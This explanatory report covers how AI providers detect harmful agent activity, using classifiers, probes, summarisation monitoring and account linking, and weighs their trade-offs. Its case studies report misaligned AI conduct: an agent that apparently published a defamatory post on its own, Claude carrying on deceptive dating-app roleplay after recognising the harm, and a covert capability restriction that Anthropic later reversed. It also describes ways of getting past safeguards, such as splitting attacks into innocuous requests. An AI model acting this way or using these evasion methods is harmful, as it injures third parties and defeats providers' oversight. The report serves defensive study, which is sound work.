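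The operator eventually came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh quoted the statement in his fourth post. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent mentioned a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and told the agent only to "act more professional" once complaints arrived. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also quotes an apology that began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

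In the statement, the operator did not explain why they kept the agent running for six days after the attack, a period that includes the last 51 hours of the long run. No one can confirm that the agent acted alone, either. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that it did, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The speed of the work and the difference in writing style support his view, but the operator had an obvious interest in denying involvement, and no outsider has the agent's full logs.

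*No One to Blame* (2026) reports that nobody could identify the operator for more than a week, while Shambaugh gives the period as six days. Either way, the search failed, and the operator came forward voluntarily without ever giving a name. The agent became inactive on GitHub after Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down.

### What the providers would have needed

The operator had switched the agent among models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything it did. Neither the operator nor Shambaugh named the providers, and none of them is known to have noticed the attack or acted on it.

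Even without the full picture, one provider may have received the important part. Requests carry the agent's recent history, including steps that another company's model handled, so the provider whose model wrote the blog post may have received the rejected code, the research into Shambaugh and the agent's hostile personality file all at once. That provider would also have had the account details that Shambaugh was looking for.

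It still had to recognise the request as harmful. The personality file was written in ordinary English and contained no jailbreak. Its instructions included "have strong opinions", "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole." People often ask a model to help them write an angry post about a decision they dislike, and most such posts are lawful. This one differed because it made false claims about a private individual and apparently no human had read it. A provider could perhaps have noticed that the history contained hardly any human messages, but it would have had to check the claims to find out that they were false.

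The provider also had little time to act. It could have refused to write the post, or stopped the reply containing the command to publish it. Once the post was online, closing the account could only prevent further posts. The operator could then have sent the agent's requests to one of the other providers, so each of them would have had to recognise the agent on its own or hear about it from the first provider.

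In his first post, Shambaugh wrote that no central actor could shut such agents down. That is true of the model companies if an operator can move freely among them, but it overlooks GitHub, which hosted both the agent's account and its blog. GitHub could have removed the attack without knowing who ran the agent or which model it used. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account visible as a public record.

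### Agent identifiers

Shambaugh called for rules that would identify AI agents, make their owners traceable and require platforms to enforce both. One way to do this is to attach a public code, called an agent identifier, to whatever an agent posts. A trusted body could then match the code to the operator. The end-user identifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic accept don't serve this purpose, because people outside the provider never see them.

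MJ Rathbun already used a consistent name, and other programmers had recognised it as an agent within a day. A label would have added little unless it led to the operator. A label issued by a model provider might have changed every time the operator switched models, so GitHub would have been a better place to require one. GitHub would have had to catch operators who didn't declare their agents, which is difficult because agents use the same tools as human programmers. Rathbun's operator had given the agent separate accounts to protect personal data, and might well have declined to register it.

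A register of operators' legal names would also put at risk people who use agents to publish lawful criticism anonymously, because a government could demand the names or a thief could steal them. An independent body could keep the register and release a name only on a court order, but getting an order would have been slow, and Shambaugh didn't need a name. He wanted to know how the agent was configured, and he had offered to let the operator contact him anonymously. A register that forwarded messages without revealing who received them would have met his needs and exposed the operator much less, though it would do little against an operator who ignored the messages.

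### Reports from outside

Providers can learn of harm from people who see its effects. Anthropic first found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which also helped confirm who was involved. The company's usage policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, includes an email address for reporting harmful output.

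Shambaugh could have sent a report, but he didn't know which company's model had written the post, so he would have had to write to every likely provider. Each provider would then have had to find the right account among all its customers. That might have been feasible here, because the agent's username probably appeared in many of its requests and the 1,100-word post was public, so a provider could have searched its stored text for either one. A provider that found a match could have warned the operator or suspended the account while the agent was still running. Of the three remedies, this one needed the fewest new systems. The search would have failed if the operator's contract prevented the provider from storing requests, or if the provider had already deleted them.

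The privacy objection is that a stranger's complaint would trigger a search through customers' private work. A company embarrassed by an anonymous article could report it as the work of a harmful agent to try to expose its author. A provider can limit this abuse by requiring evidence of harm, searching only for the published text and never telling the complainant who the customer is. The provider would still have to judge disputes such as the one over matplotlib, in which many readers took the agent's side.

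### Matching records between providers

Providers could address the problem of an agent that uses several companies' models by sharing information. They already share some after finding a serious case. When Anthropic shut down a network of fake dating apps that used Claude for its conversations, it shared its findings with the other AI companies whose models the network used. A provider that had identified MJ Rathbun could likewise have sent the others the agent's username and asked them to look for it. This would have worked only after one company had noticed the agent, either on its own or from a report.

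Matching users across providers could also be automatic. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that gives developers access to many models through one connection. When a developer supplies a code for an end user, Vercel sends the same code to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, whichever handles the request. If the providers compared the codes they had flagged, they could discover that one person was splitting a suspicious task among them. Vercel doesn't describe providers doing this. It introduced the codes so that a provider could block one user instead of a developer's whole team.

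This would probably not have caught MJ Rathbun's operator, who may have held a separate account with each company and had no reason to attach the same code to all of them. The companies would have had to compare payment cards, phone numbers or internet addresses, which are much more sensitive. Even hashed email addresses offer limited protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them the same way and look for matches. Routine comparison would let companies record what a person does across competing services, and one provider's false alarm could shut an innocent customer out of all of them.

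Providers could avoid most of this by sharing details only of accounts that a person has reviewed and confirmed as harmful. The review would make sharing slower, but there is time for it when an agent stays online for six days. The shared records would still omit any work the operator had given to an open-weight model running on their own computer.

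## Detecting harm in a single request

A provider that doesn't know who is running an agent can still judge what the agent asks for. It has to do this quickly at every step, because the agent is waiting for the reply.

The first safeguard is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that when testers sent harmful prompts in seven languages with additional safeguards off, the model avoided giving harmful help in 94.67% of cases. Anthropic graded strictly, counting as failures even replies that discouraged drug use but contained too much practical detail.

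Providers add separate checks to catch such failures. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all adopted stronger protections for new models in 2025, including real-time monitoring, because they couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

### Classifiers and probes

In the simplest setup, one classifier reads the request before the model answers and another reads the reply as the model writes it. Each gives the text a score, and the provider blocks anything above a chosen threshold. Anthropic published such a system in 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper on its successor, reports that the 2025 system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

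The output classifier checks a reply without the request that prompted it, so it can miss a reply that looks harmless on its own but is dangerous as an answer to that request. The Anthropic team therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the reply and the request together. Testers who tried to break it found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as in the older pair of classifiers, but the new classifier needed 50% more computation.

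A check on the request can delay the start of a reply. The exchange classifier need not delay the rest, because it scores the text in small batches while the model is still writing. But the user may see the beginning of a harmful reply before the classifier stops it. In some of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, which they acknowledge may understate how often attacks succeed.

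A probe is much cheaper because it doesn't need a second model. A language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word) it handles. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, the team estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion calculations per token. The probe should also add almost no delay, because the model has already computed the activations.

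Training a probe is harder than running one because each training exchange has a single label, but the probe has to score every token. An exchange that ends in weapon instructions may begin with ordinary chemistry. The team averaged the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word couldn't trigger a refusal. It also weighted the training toward the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that the probe could still give a harmless beginning a low score.

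The best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in a set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attempts to break the safeguards. It nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The probe and the classifier made different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than combining the scores of two classifiers.

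### Staged checks

A provider can screen all its traffic with a check that uses little compute and send only the doubtful cases to one that uses more. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't cause a refusal, so the provider can set a low threshold for flagging. In the Anthropic team's final design, a probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier a weight of 0.45.

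Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with three earlier ones. The first row shows their own version of the older pair, which refused less traffic than the system Anthropic published in 2025.

| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
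| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

If the older pair still added 23% to the cost of running the model, the final design would add less than 1%. At that price, cost is no longer much of a reason to leave traffic unchecked. The evidence on security is weaker. The weaknesses column measures missed harm, but its last figure rests on a single discovery in about 198,000 attempts. The last column counts correct and mistaken refusals together, so it measures neither missed harm nor false alarms. All four designs looked only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a provider that wants to catch cyberattacks needs further checks.

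OpenAI also uses two stages. A fast classifier first checks whether the text is about biology, and if it is, a second check that uses more compute follows. Anthropic's first stage in the 2026 paper looked for attempts to get past the safeguards. A topic filter is presumably harder to evade, since it is difficult to get useful help with a virus without mentioning biology, but it also sends harmless biology requests, such as students' homework, to the second stage. Anthropic has since moved closer to this approach. In Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity probe forwards anything it flags as related to cybersecurity.

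### Why most flags can be wrong

In a hypothetical example, a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful requests (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones a day. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 95 out of 10,095, or 0.94%.

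The detector is accurate by most standards, but its precision is low because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one. At that ratio, even a tiny error rate produces more false flags than there are harmful requests.

The provider now adds a second check that keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. About 86 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones remain flagged, so precision rises to 46%. But the provider now misses about 14 harmful requests a day, up from five.

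If the provider blocks everything the first check flags, it refuses about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. It might accept that ratio to prevent a biological weapon, but not to prevent spam. With both checks, it refuses slightly more than one harmless request for each harmful one it stops.

Human review depends even more on the second check. At five minutes a case, reviewing 10,095 flags a day would take about 840 hours, or full-time work for 105 people, while two people could review the 186 left after the second check. Human reviewers would still be too slow to approve requests before the model answers, so they are more useful afterwards, when the provider is deciding what to do about the account.

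False alarms affect agents more than people who ask a chatbot one question, because agents make so many requests. At the first check's error rate, an agent making 200 harmless requests would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm if every request were equally likely to cause one. In practice, false alarms cluster around sensitive subjects. An agent that tests a company's network security may deal with such subjects all day, while one that books restaurants may never encounter them.

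### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic accepted many false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

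Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. Anthropic would prefer to allow many low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but blocks a large fraction of them as part of its safety margin. Benign uses, such as debugging, should go through, though the classifiers block some by mistake.

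The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only the harmless requests in the margin, and would need a stronger technique to reach the dangerous ones.

A provider can catch more harmful requests by lowering the score at which it blocks. In the invented example, a lower threshold might raise recall from 95% to 99% and the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. The provider would then block four more harmful requests a day and 90,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much harm the four requests would have done and on what happens to the 90,000 harmless ones.

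### Fallback to a weaker model

When a request to Fable 5 was flagged, the user usually still got an answer through fallback, which means the provider sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered these requests and the user saw a notice. Software that used the API got fallback only if its developer had set it up, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.

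Fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive for an honest user, and it still denies an attacker the stronger model's abilities. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, wrote a working attack on the Firefox browser's code in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. An attacker who triggers the fallback therefore loses most of the advantage of using Fable 5, but still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 will give.

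At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is only a rough measure of inconvenience, because it includes sessions in which the classifiers were right, and it doesn't measure how many harmful requests got through. SecurityBrief UK quotes a practitioner who took it for a false positive rate of about 5% and found far more false alarms in the firm's own security work. Both can be true, because the average over all users can be low even if security staff, who routinely write about software flaws and attacks, trigger the classifiers constantly.

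### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that deliberately made its answers less effective, without telling the user, when it detected work on building frontier language models, such as the infrastructure for training them. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. That would be 3,000 requests a day at the invented provider, but the percentage doesn't show how many of them would come from people building rival models.

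Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models without equivalent safeguards. It already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and reasoned that a technical restriction would stop those most willing to ignore the ban.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's. His objection applies to any such restriction, visible or not.

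Secrecy creates a further problem for agents. An agent's software can react to a refusal, but if the agent receives a bad answer that looks good, it will base its later steps on that answer. The operator may then spend days looking for a fault in the code, or publish a false research result.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch and apologised. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it said it had kept the safeguard hidden so that it could release the model quickly with few false positives. It reasoned that users can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so making one robust takes time, whereas a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target.

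Secrecy has an advantage, since every visible refusal gives an attacker information. Anthropic's tests use an automated attacker that gets this feedback and can try up to 400 times. But the secrecy also meant that the safeguard disadvantaged honest users without their knowledge and left them no way to report mistakes. Flagged requests now fall back visibly, as they do for cybersecurity and biology, and the API gives a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false positives as a result. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the whole category.

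### Fewer false alarms

Some of the strangest complaints involved biology. According to Noqta (2026), a technology site, one researcher triggered the fallback by typing only "Hello", and an immunologist found that the word "cancer" counted as a biosecurity risk. These anecdotes don't show how common such errors were. But the broad blocking was deliberate. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

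Anthropic used a broad classifier because harmful and useful biology can look alike. Researchers have to grow a dangerous pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. The broad classifier let everyone else use the model while Anthropic worked on a more precise one. Anthropic says waiting for the more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

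On 7 August, Anthropic introduced the more precise version of the classifier, after rewriting its rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulting experts, producing new training data and retraining it. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% from their level at launch. People could ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or laboratory results with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, so the model remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

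The 85% drop in fallbacks measures only the reduction in inconvenience to users. A classifier that had stopped working would also produce fewer fallbacks, so readers also need to know how many harmful requests the new version misses. Anthropic checked that the classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't give that number.

After a reported bypass led to Fable 5's suspension in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures missed harm for only one technique. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, though cybersecurity false alarms later decreased.

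Fable 5.1, released in September, cut cybersecurity false positives (harmless requests wrongly flagged) by 60%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Only some of that reduction came from a classifier that is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, because Anthropic also changed its policy. It now lets Fable users look for flaws in source code, though it still blocks them from writing exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in). It also still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code and defenders usually have it.

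### What the checks miss

To measure missed harm, a provider needs requests that it already knows are harmful. Anthropic ran such a test on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers and found that they "fully saturate" it, meaning they reached the top score. This shows that the cut in false positives didn't come from ignoring obvious attacks, but not how well the classifiers handle unusual ones, because a test can't reveal a classifier's remaining weaknesses once the classifier gets the top score.

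Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

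Neither test measures recall on real traffic, which the invented example assumed was known. A provider can estimate precision by checking a sample of the requests its detector flagged. To estimate recall, it would have to find the harmful requests among the millions that the detector passed. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen requests to find one, on average.

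### Harmful tasks made of ordinary requests

An agent might look up where a woman works, when her gym classes take place and what car she drives. Each search is ordinary, but together they would help someone stalk her. A classifier may recognise the pattern from the earlier searches included in the latest request.

A classifier may recognise a harmful pattern late. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports a test in which a model had up to 300 turns to write exploits for known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The classifiers missed only three of 410 attempts. But the first flag came after 27 turns on average, probably because much of the early work was reading and testing code, which ordinary programmers also do. A real agent could do some of its damage before the first flag.

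Some of the information that makes a task harmful never appears in the text of the request. A penetration tester and a criminal may have an agent take identical steps, and the difference is whether the system's owner agreed. Either can claim in the instructions that the owner agreed. Accidents like the one at PocketOS involve no bad intention to detect.

The conversation history doesn't help if someone spreads the work over separate chats. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours on tasks that each required a working exploit for a publicly known flaw. The classifiers blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, the testers divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixes and explanations, and never showed Fable the target or the purpose. Four of those sessions led to a working exploit, and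 in all four a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

Anthropic expects weaker models could have done about as well without Fable's help. If so, the testers got little from these requests that they couldn't have got elsewhere. If not, a better classifier wouldn't solve the problem, because it would correctly allow each request. Anthropic could block that kind of request altogether, but then programmers would lose help fixing the same flaws.

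## Detecting harm across many requests

A provider can catch a harmful task that someone has split into harmless-looking requests only by comparing the requests with one another, usually after the model has answered them. This requires storing records, which some contracts limit. Software does most of the reading, and human investigators take over once an account looks suspicious.

### How weak evidence adds up

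In an invented example, one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are 1.5 times as likely as ordinary users to make a certain kind of request, such as asking an agent to list the programs running on a server. One such request raises the chance that the account belongs to an attacker from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 67,000, which is still too low for any provider to act on.

Each further request multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, as long as it is independent of the earlier ones. After n such requests:

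odds of an attacker = (1 ÷ 100,000) × 1.5ⁿ

| Independent requests | Combined weight of the evidence | Odds that the account belongs to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 to 67,000 |
| 10 | 58 | 1 to 1,700 |
| 20 | 3,300 | 1 to 30 |
| 30 | 192,000 | about 2 to 1 |

Thirty requests, each of which provides almost no evidence on its own, together make it more likely than not that the account belongs to an attacker. One in three accounts with this much evidence against them would still be innocent, so the provider has good reason to look more closely but not yet to close the account.

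Many real requests come from the same job, so they aren't independent. An administrator who lists the programs on one server will probably do the same on the next four, and those later requests add little evidence. If the 30 requests come from six jobs and only the first request in each job counts as new evidence, the combined weight is 1.5⁶, or about 11. The odds are then 1 to 8,800, and a system that treated all 30 requests as independent would overstate them by a factor of about 17,000.

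Dependence between requests can also strengthen the evidence of harm. One request may name a company and another may test a list of passwords, both of which are routine for a security team. If the passwords came from that company's stolen files, the two requests are much more suspicious together than their separate scores indicate. Adding up the scores would miss this connection, so a monitoring system has to work out how requests relate to each other.

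The provider also has to count the requests that look ordinary. Suppose suspicious requests make up 3% of attackers' requests and 2% of everyone else's. An innocent account that sends 1,500 requests will then send about 30 suspicious ones. Each of the other 1,470 is very slight evidence of an ordinary user, and if all the requests are independent, the full record makes the account about 18 times less likely to be an attacker's than it seemed before any requests were counted. This helps a thief who uses a stolen key, because the owner's ordinary requests offset the suspicious ones.

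### Summarising one user's work

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer. A user who asks it to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier can't distinguish the two from a single click.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described Anthropic's solution in February 2025. A language model first summarizes each exchange, cutting what can be hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. The summary records what the user seemed to want and what happened as a result. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites the exchanges that support it. A human reviewer who agrees that the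 report points to a violation then reads the cited exchanges and a random sample of others.

The random sample is a useful precaution because the model that flags a user as suspicious also chooses the examples. Staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. The user-level reports are harder to grade because they involve more inference. Sumers and colleagues called them highly reliable in practice but gave no figure.

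The method can also catch harms that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic gave the model a description of expected harms and told it to flag anything else that was plainly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which weren't in the description. Apart from known testers, though, the worst behaviour it had found by then was some advertising spam on online marketplaces, so its use had provided little experience of detecting a serious attack.

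### Searching across users

A report on one user won't reveal a scheme split into small parts across 100 accounts. Anthropic built another system, Clio, to find patterns across accounts. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain that a model first describes each conversation, for instance by its topic. The system turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers, and uses these to group the descriptions. A model then gives each group a title and a summary, and arranges the groups under broader headings that an analyst can browse.

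In one case, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff looked into the accounts, concluded that they were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Clio also led staff to accounts that were reselling Claude. Clio compares conversations by meaning, so it caught several schemes that a search for identical text would have missed because their requests were formatted differently.

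Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics were known, Clio put 94% in the right category. The test measured how well Clio sorts common topics, which is easier than finding a few attackers.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns that many conversations share. The groups it forms can also mix harmless users with harmful ones, so a person reviews the conversations before Anthropic bans anyone in a group.

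Anthropic studies how people use Claude with a research version of Clio, which has stronger privacy protections than the safety version. The research version discards small groups of chats, such as those with fewer than 50, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's. The safety version keeps small groups and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Anthropic could hardly catch a small ring of attackers without these features, but the privacy tests it published for the research version don't apply to the safety version.

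Clio can also find weaknesses in the classifiers that check single requests. The team had a Claude model rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for groups where its ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. This comparison can't reveal harm that both the classifiers and the rating model miss.

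Anthropic developed both systems for its 2024 models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes the company's methods for detecting cyberattacks as of June 2026, which combine classifiers, probes and investigations by its threat intelligence team. Anthropic was also developing ways to detect agents that, without a human, carry out long series of steps or choose their next move inside a network. Anthropic's EFS system and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing now search for patterns in records that the customer holds.

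### Linking accounts

To combine evidence from several accounts, a provider has to know that the same person or group controls them. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, according to Anthropic. The person's software always requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 descriptions of images. Such a fixed set of quantities is stronger evidence that accounts are linked than a shared topic is, since many people write about Bangladeshi politics but few would request exactly those quantities.

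Shared internet connections can also link accounts. Anthropic found that two of three related Chinese surveillance operations reached Claude through the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. That is weak evidence on its own, because unrelated users also share exit points. The three operations also had the same mission and used similar government language.

Resellers cause the opposite problem by putting many users behind one account. One account seemed to belong to a single virus researcher, but a reseller was using it to relay messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A summary of everything the account did would have combined their activity as if it came from one user. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies, or relay servers, that a banned group of accounts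 had also used.

Anthropic shut down a group of fake dating apps on which more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The people believed they were meeting humans. The instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion app, and the deception and payments weren't visible in any single conversation. In a few conversations, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but carried on in character.

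### Investigators and tips

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about its investigation team, lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the staff who enforce its rules, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, where possible, who the user was. They then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the automated checks.

Investigating a blocked request can reveal wider activity that the block alone would not. In May 2026 a classifier stopped someone from using Claude to write a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve.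 Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

Investigators can also search old records for a type of user. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so an institution's name is a poor reason to ban someone, though it does justify a closer look.

Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report through outside tips. One was the operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI gave Anthropic the tip about the other after noticing banned users returning to its own platform. That tip led Anthropic to an account that was producing political posts in batches of 50 to imitate public opinion in Kenya. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), public reports also led the company to many accounts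 held by North Koreans who had obtained remote jobs under false identities, and private sharing with partners led it to more.

A successful tip also shows that the provider's own systems hadn't found the account, or at least hadn't found it yet.

Investigations often improve detection only for later cases. In the summer of 2025 a criminal used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals and emergency services. Anthropic banned the accounts and then began building a classifier for that type of activity.

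### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

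The attackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software kept track of the overall attack and, over many sessions, gave Claude Code one technical task at a time, each of which looked legitimate on its own. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, also lists splitting the attack into separate tasks as one of the ways the group got past Claude's safeguards.

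Anthropic estimates, from the number and timing of requests, that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking in. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. At its peak, the agent performed several operations a second, faster than a person can type, so software must have been running the attack. But honest customers also run fast agents, so Anthropic couldn't have identified the attack from its speed alone.

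Anthropic says that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. That fits with evidence building up over many requests, but Anthropic doesn't say which system detected the attack or how many requests it took.

The investigation lasted ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, so accounts it had not yet found could presumably keep operating for part of that time. It also notified affected organisations and the authorities.

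By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets, including government agencies and major technology companies. At one technology company, Claude searched internal databases, extracted data and sorted it by its value as intelligence. Claude also sometimes exaggerated its findings, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret, so the attackers had the extra work of checking its results.

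The bans may not have ended the spying. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, who could have continued without Claude. Anthropic gives no start date, so nobody outside the company can work out the time to detection, which is how long harmful activity goes on before the provider notices it. The bans came after the group had broken into a handful of about 30 targets. They may have prevented a great deal of harm, but some of the other targets might have kept the attackers out anyway.

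### GTG-20006

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking spying operation, GTG-20006, in much more detail but reveals less about how the company caught it. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic's attribution matches public reports that link the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US government has tied to Russia's SVR foreign intelligence service.

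The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and military drone makers. AI helped at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen files. The attackers' agents also checked whether security products detected their malware and kept changing it until none did. Hardly anyone except an attacker or a professional tester needs to do that repeatedly, so a long record of it should be easier to recognise than a single request to edit code.

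Before the ban, the attackers took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. They also stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. They compromised at least three hotel Wi-Fi suppliers to reach guests' devices, and targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Claude helped extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

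Anthropic doesn't explain how it noticed the group, when the group started using Claude, or when it issued the bans. One of the few clues is that the attackers spent several days taking the drone software apart.

Other companies' findings suggest a longer campaign. Microsoft (2026) dates the hotel Wi-Fi attacks to early May, and Anthropic says GTG-20006 used this method. CyberInsider reports that Microsoft had seen AI-assisted operations as early as February. If those operations used Claude, the group may have had access for months, but it could have used another model first.

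Microsoft published its findings at the end of July, and Anthropic's report covers accounts it disrupted up to August. The published record doesn't show whether Anthropic found the group before Microsoft's announcement, which would be a success for its own monitoring, or because of it, which would be a success for sharing information.

### What 832 banned accounts reveal

Case studies describe the operations a company considers most notable. To get a broader picture, Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose only some of the accounts banned in that period, those with enough detail to identify the attackers' methods.

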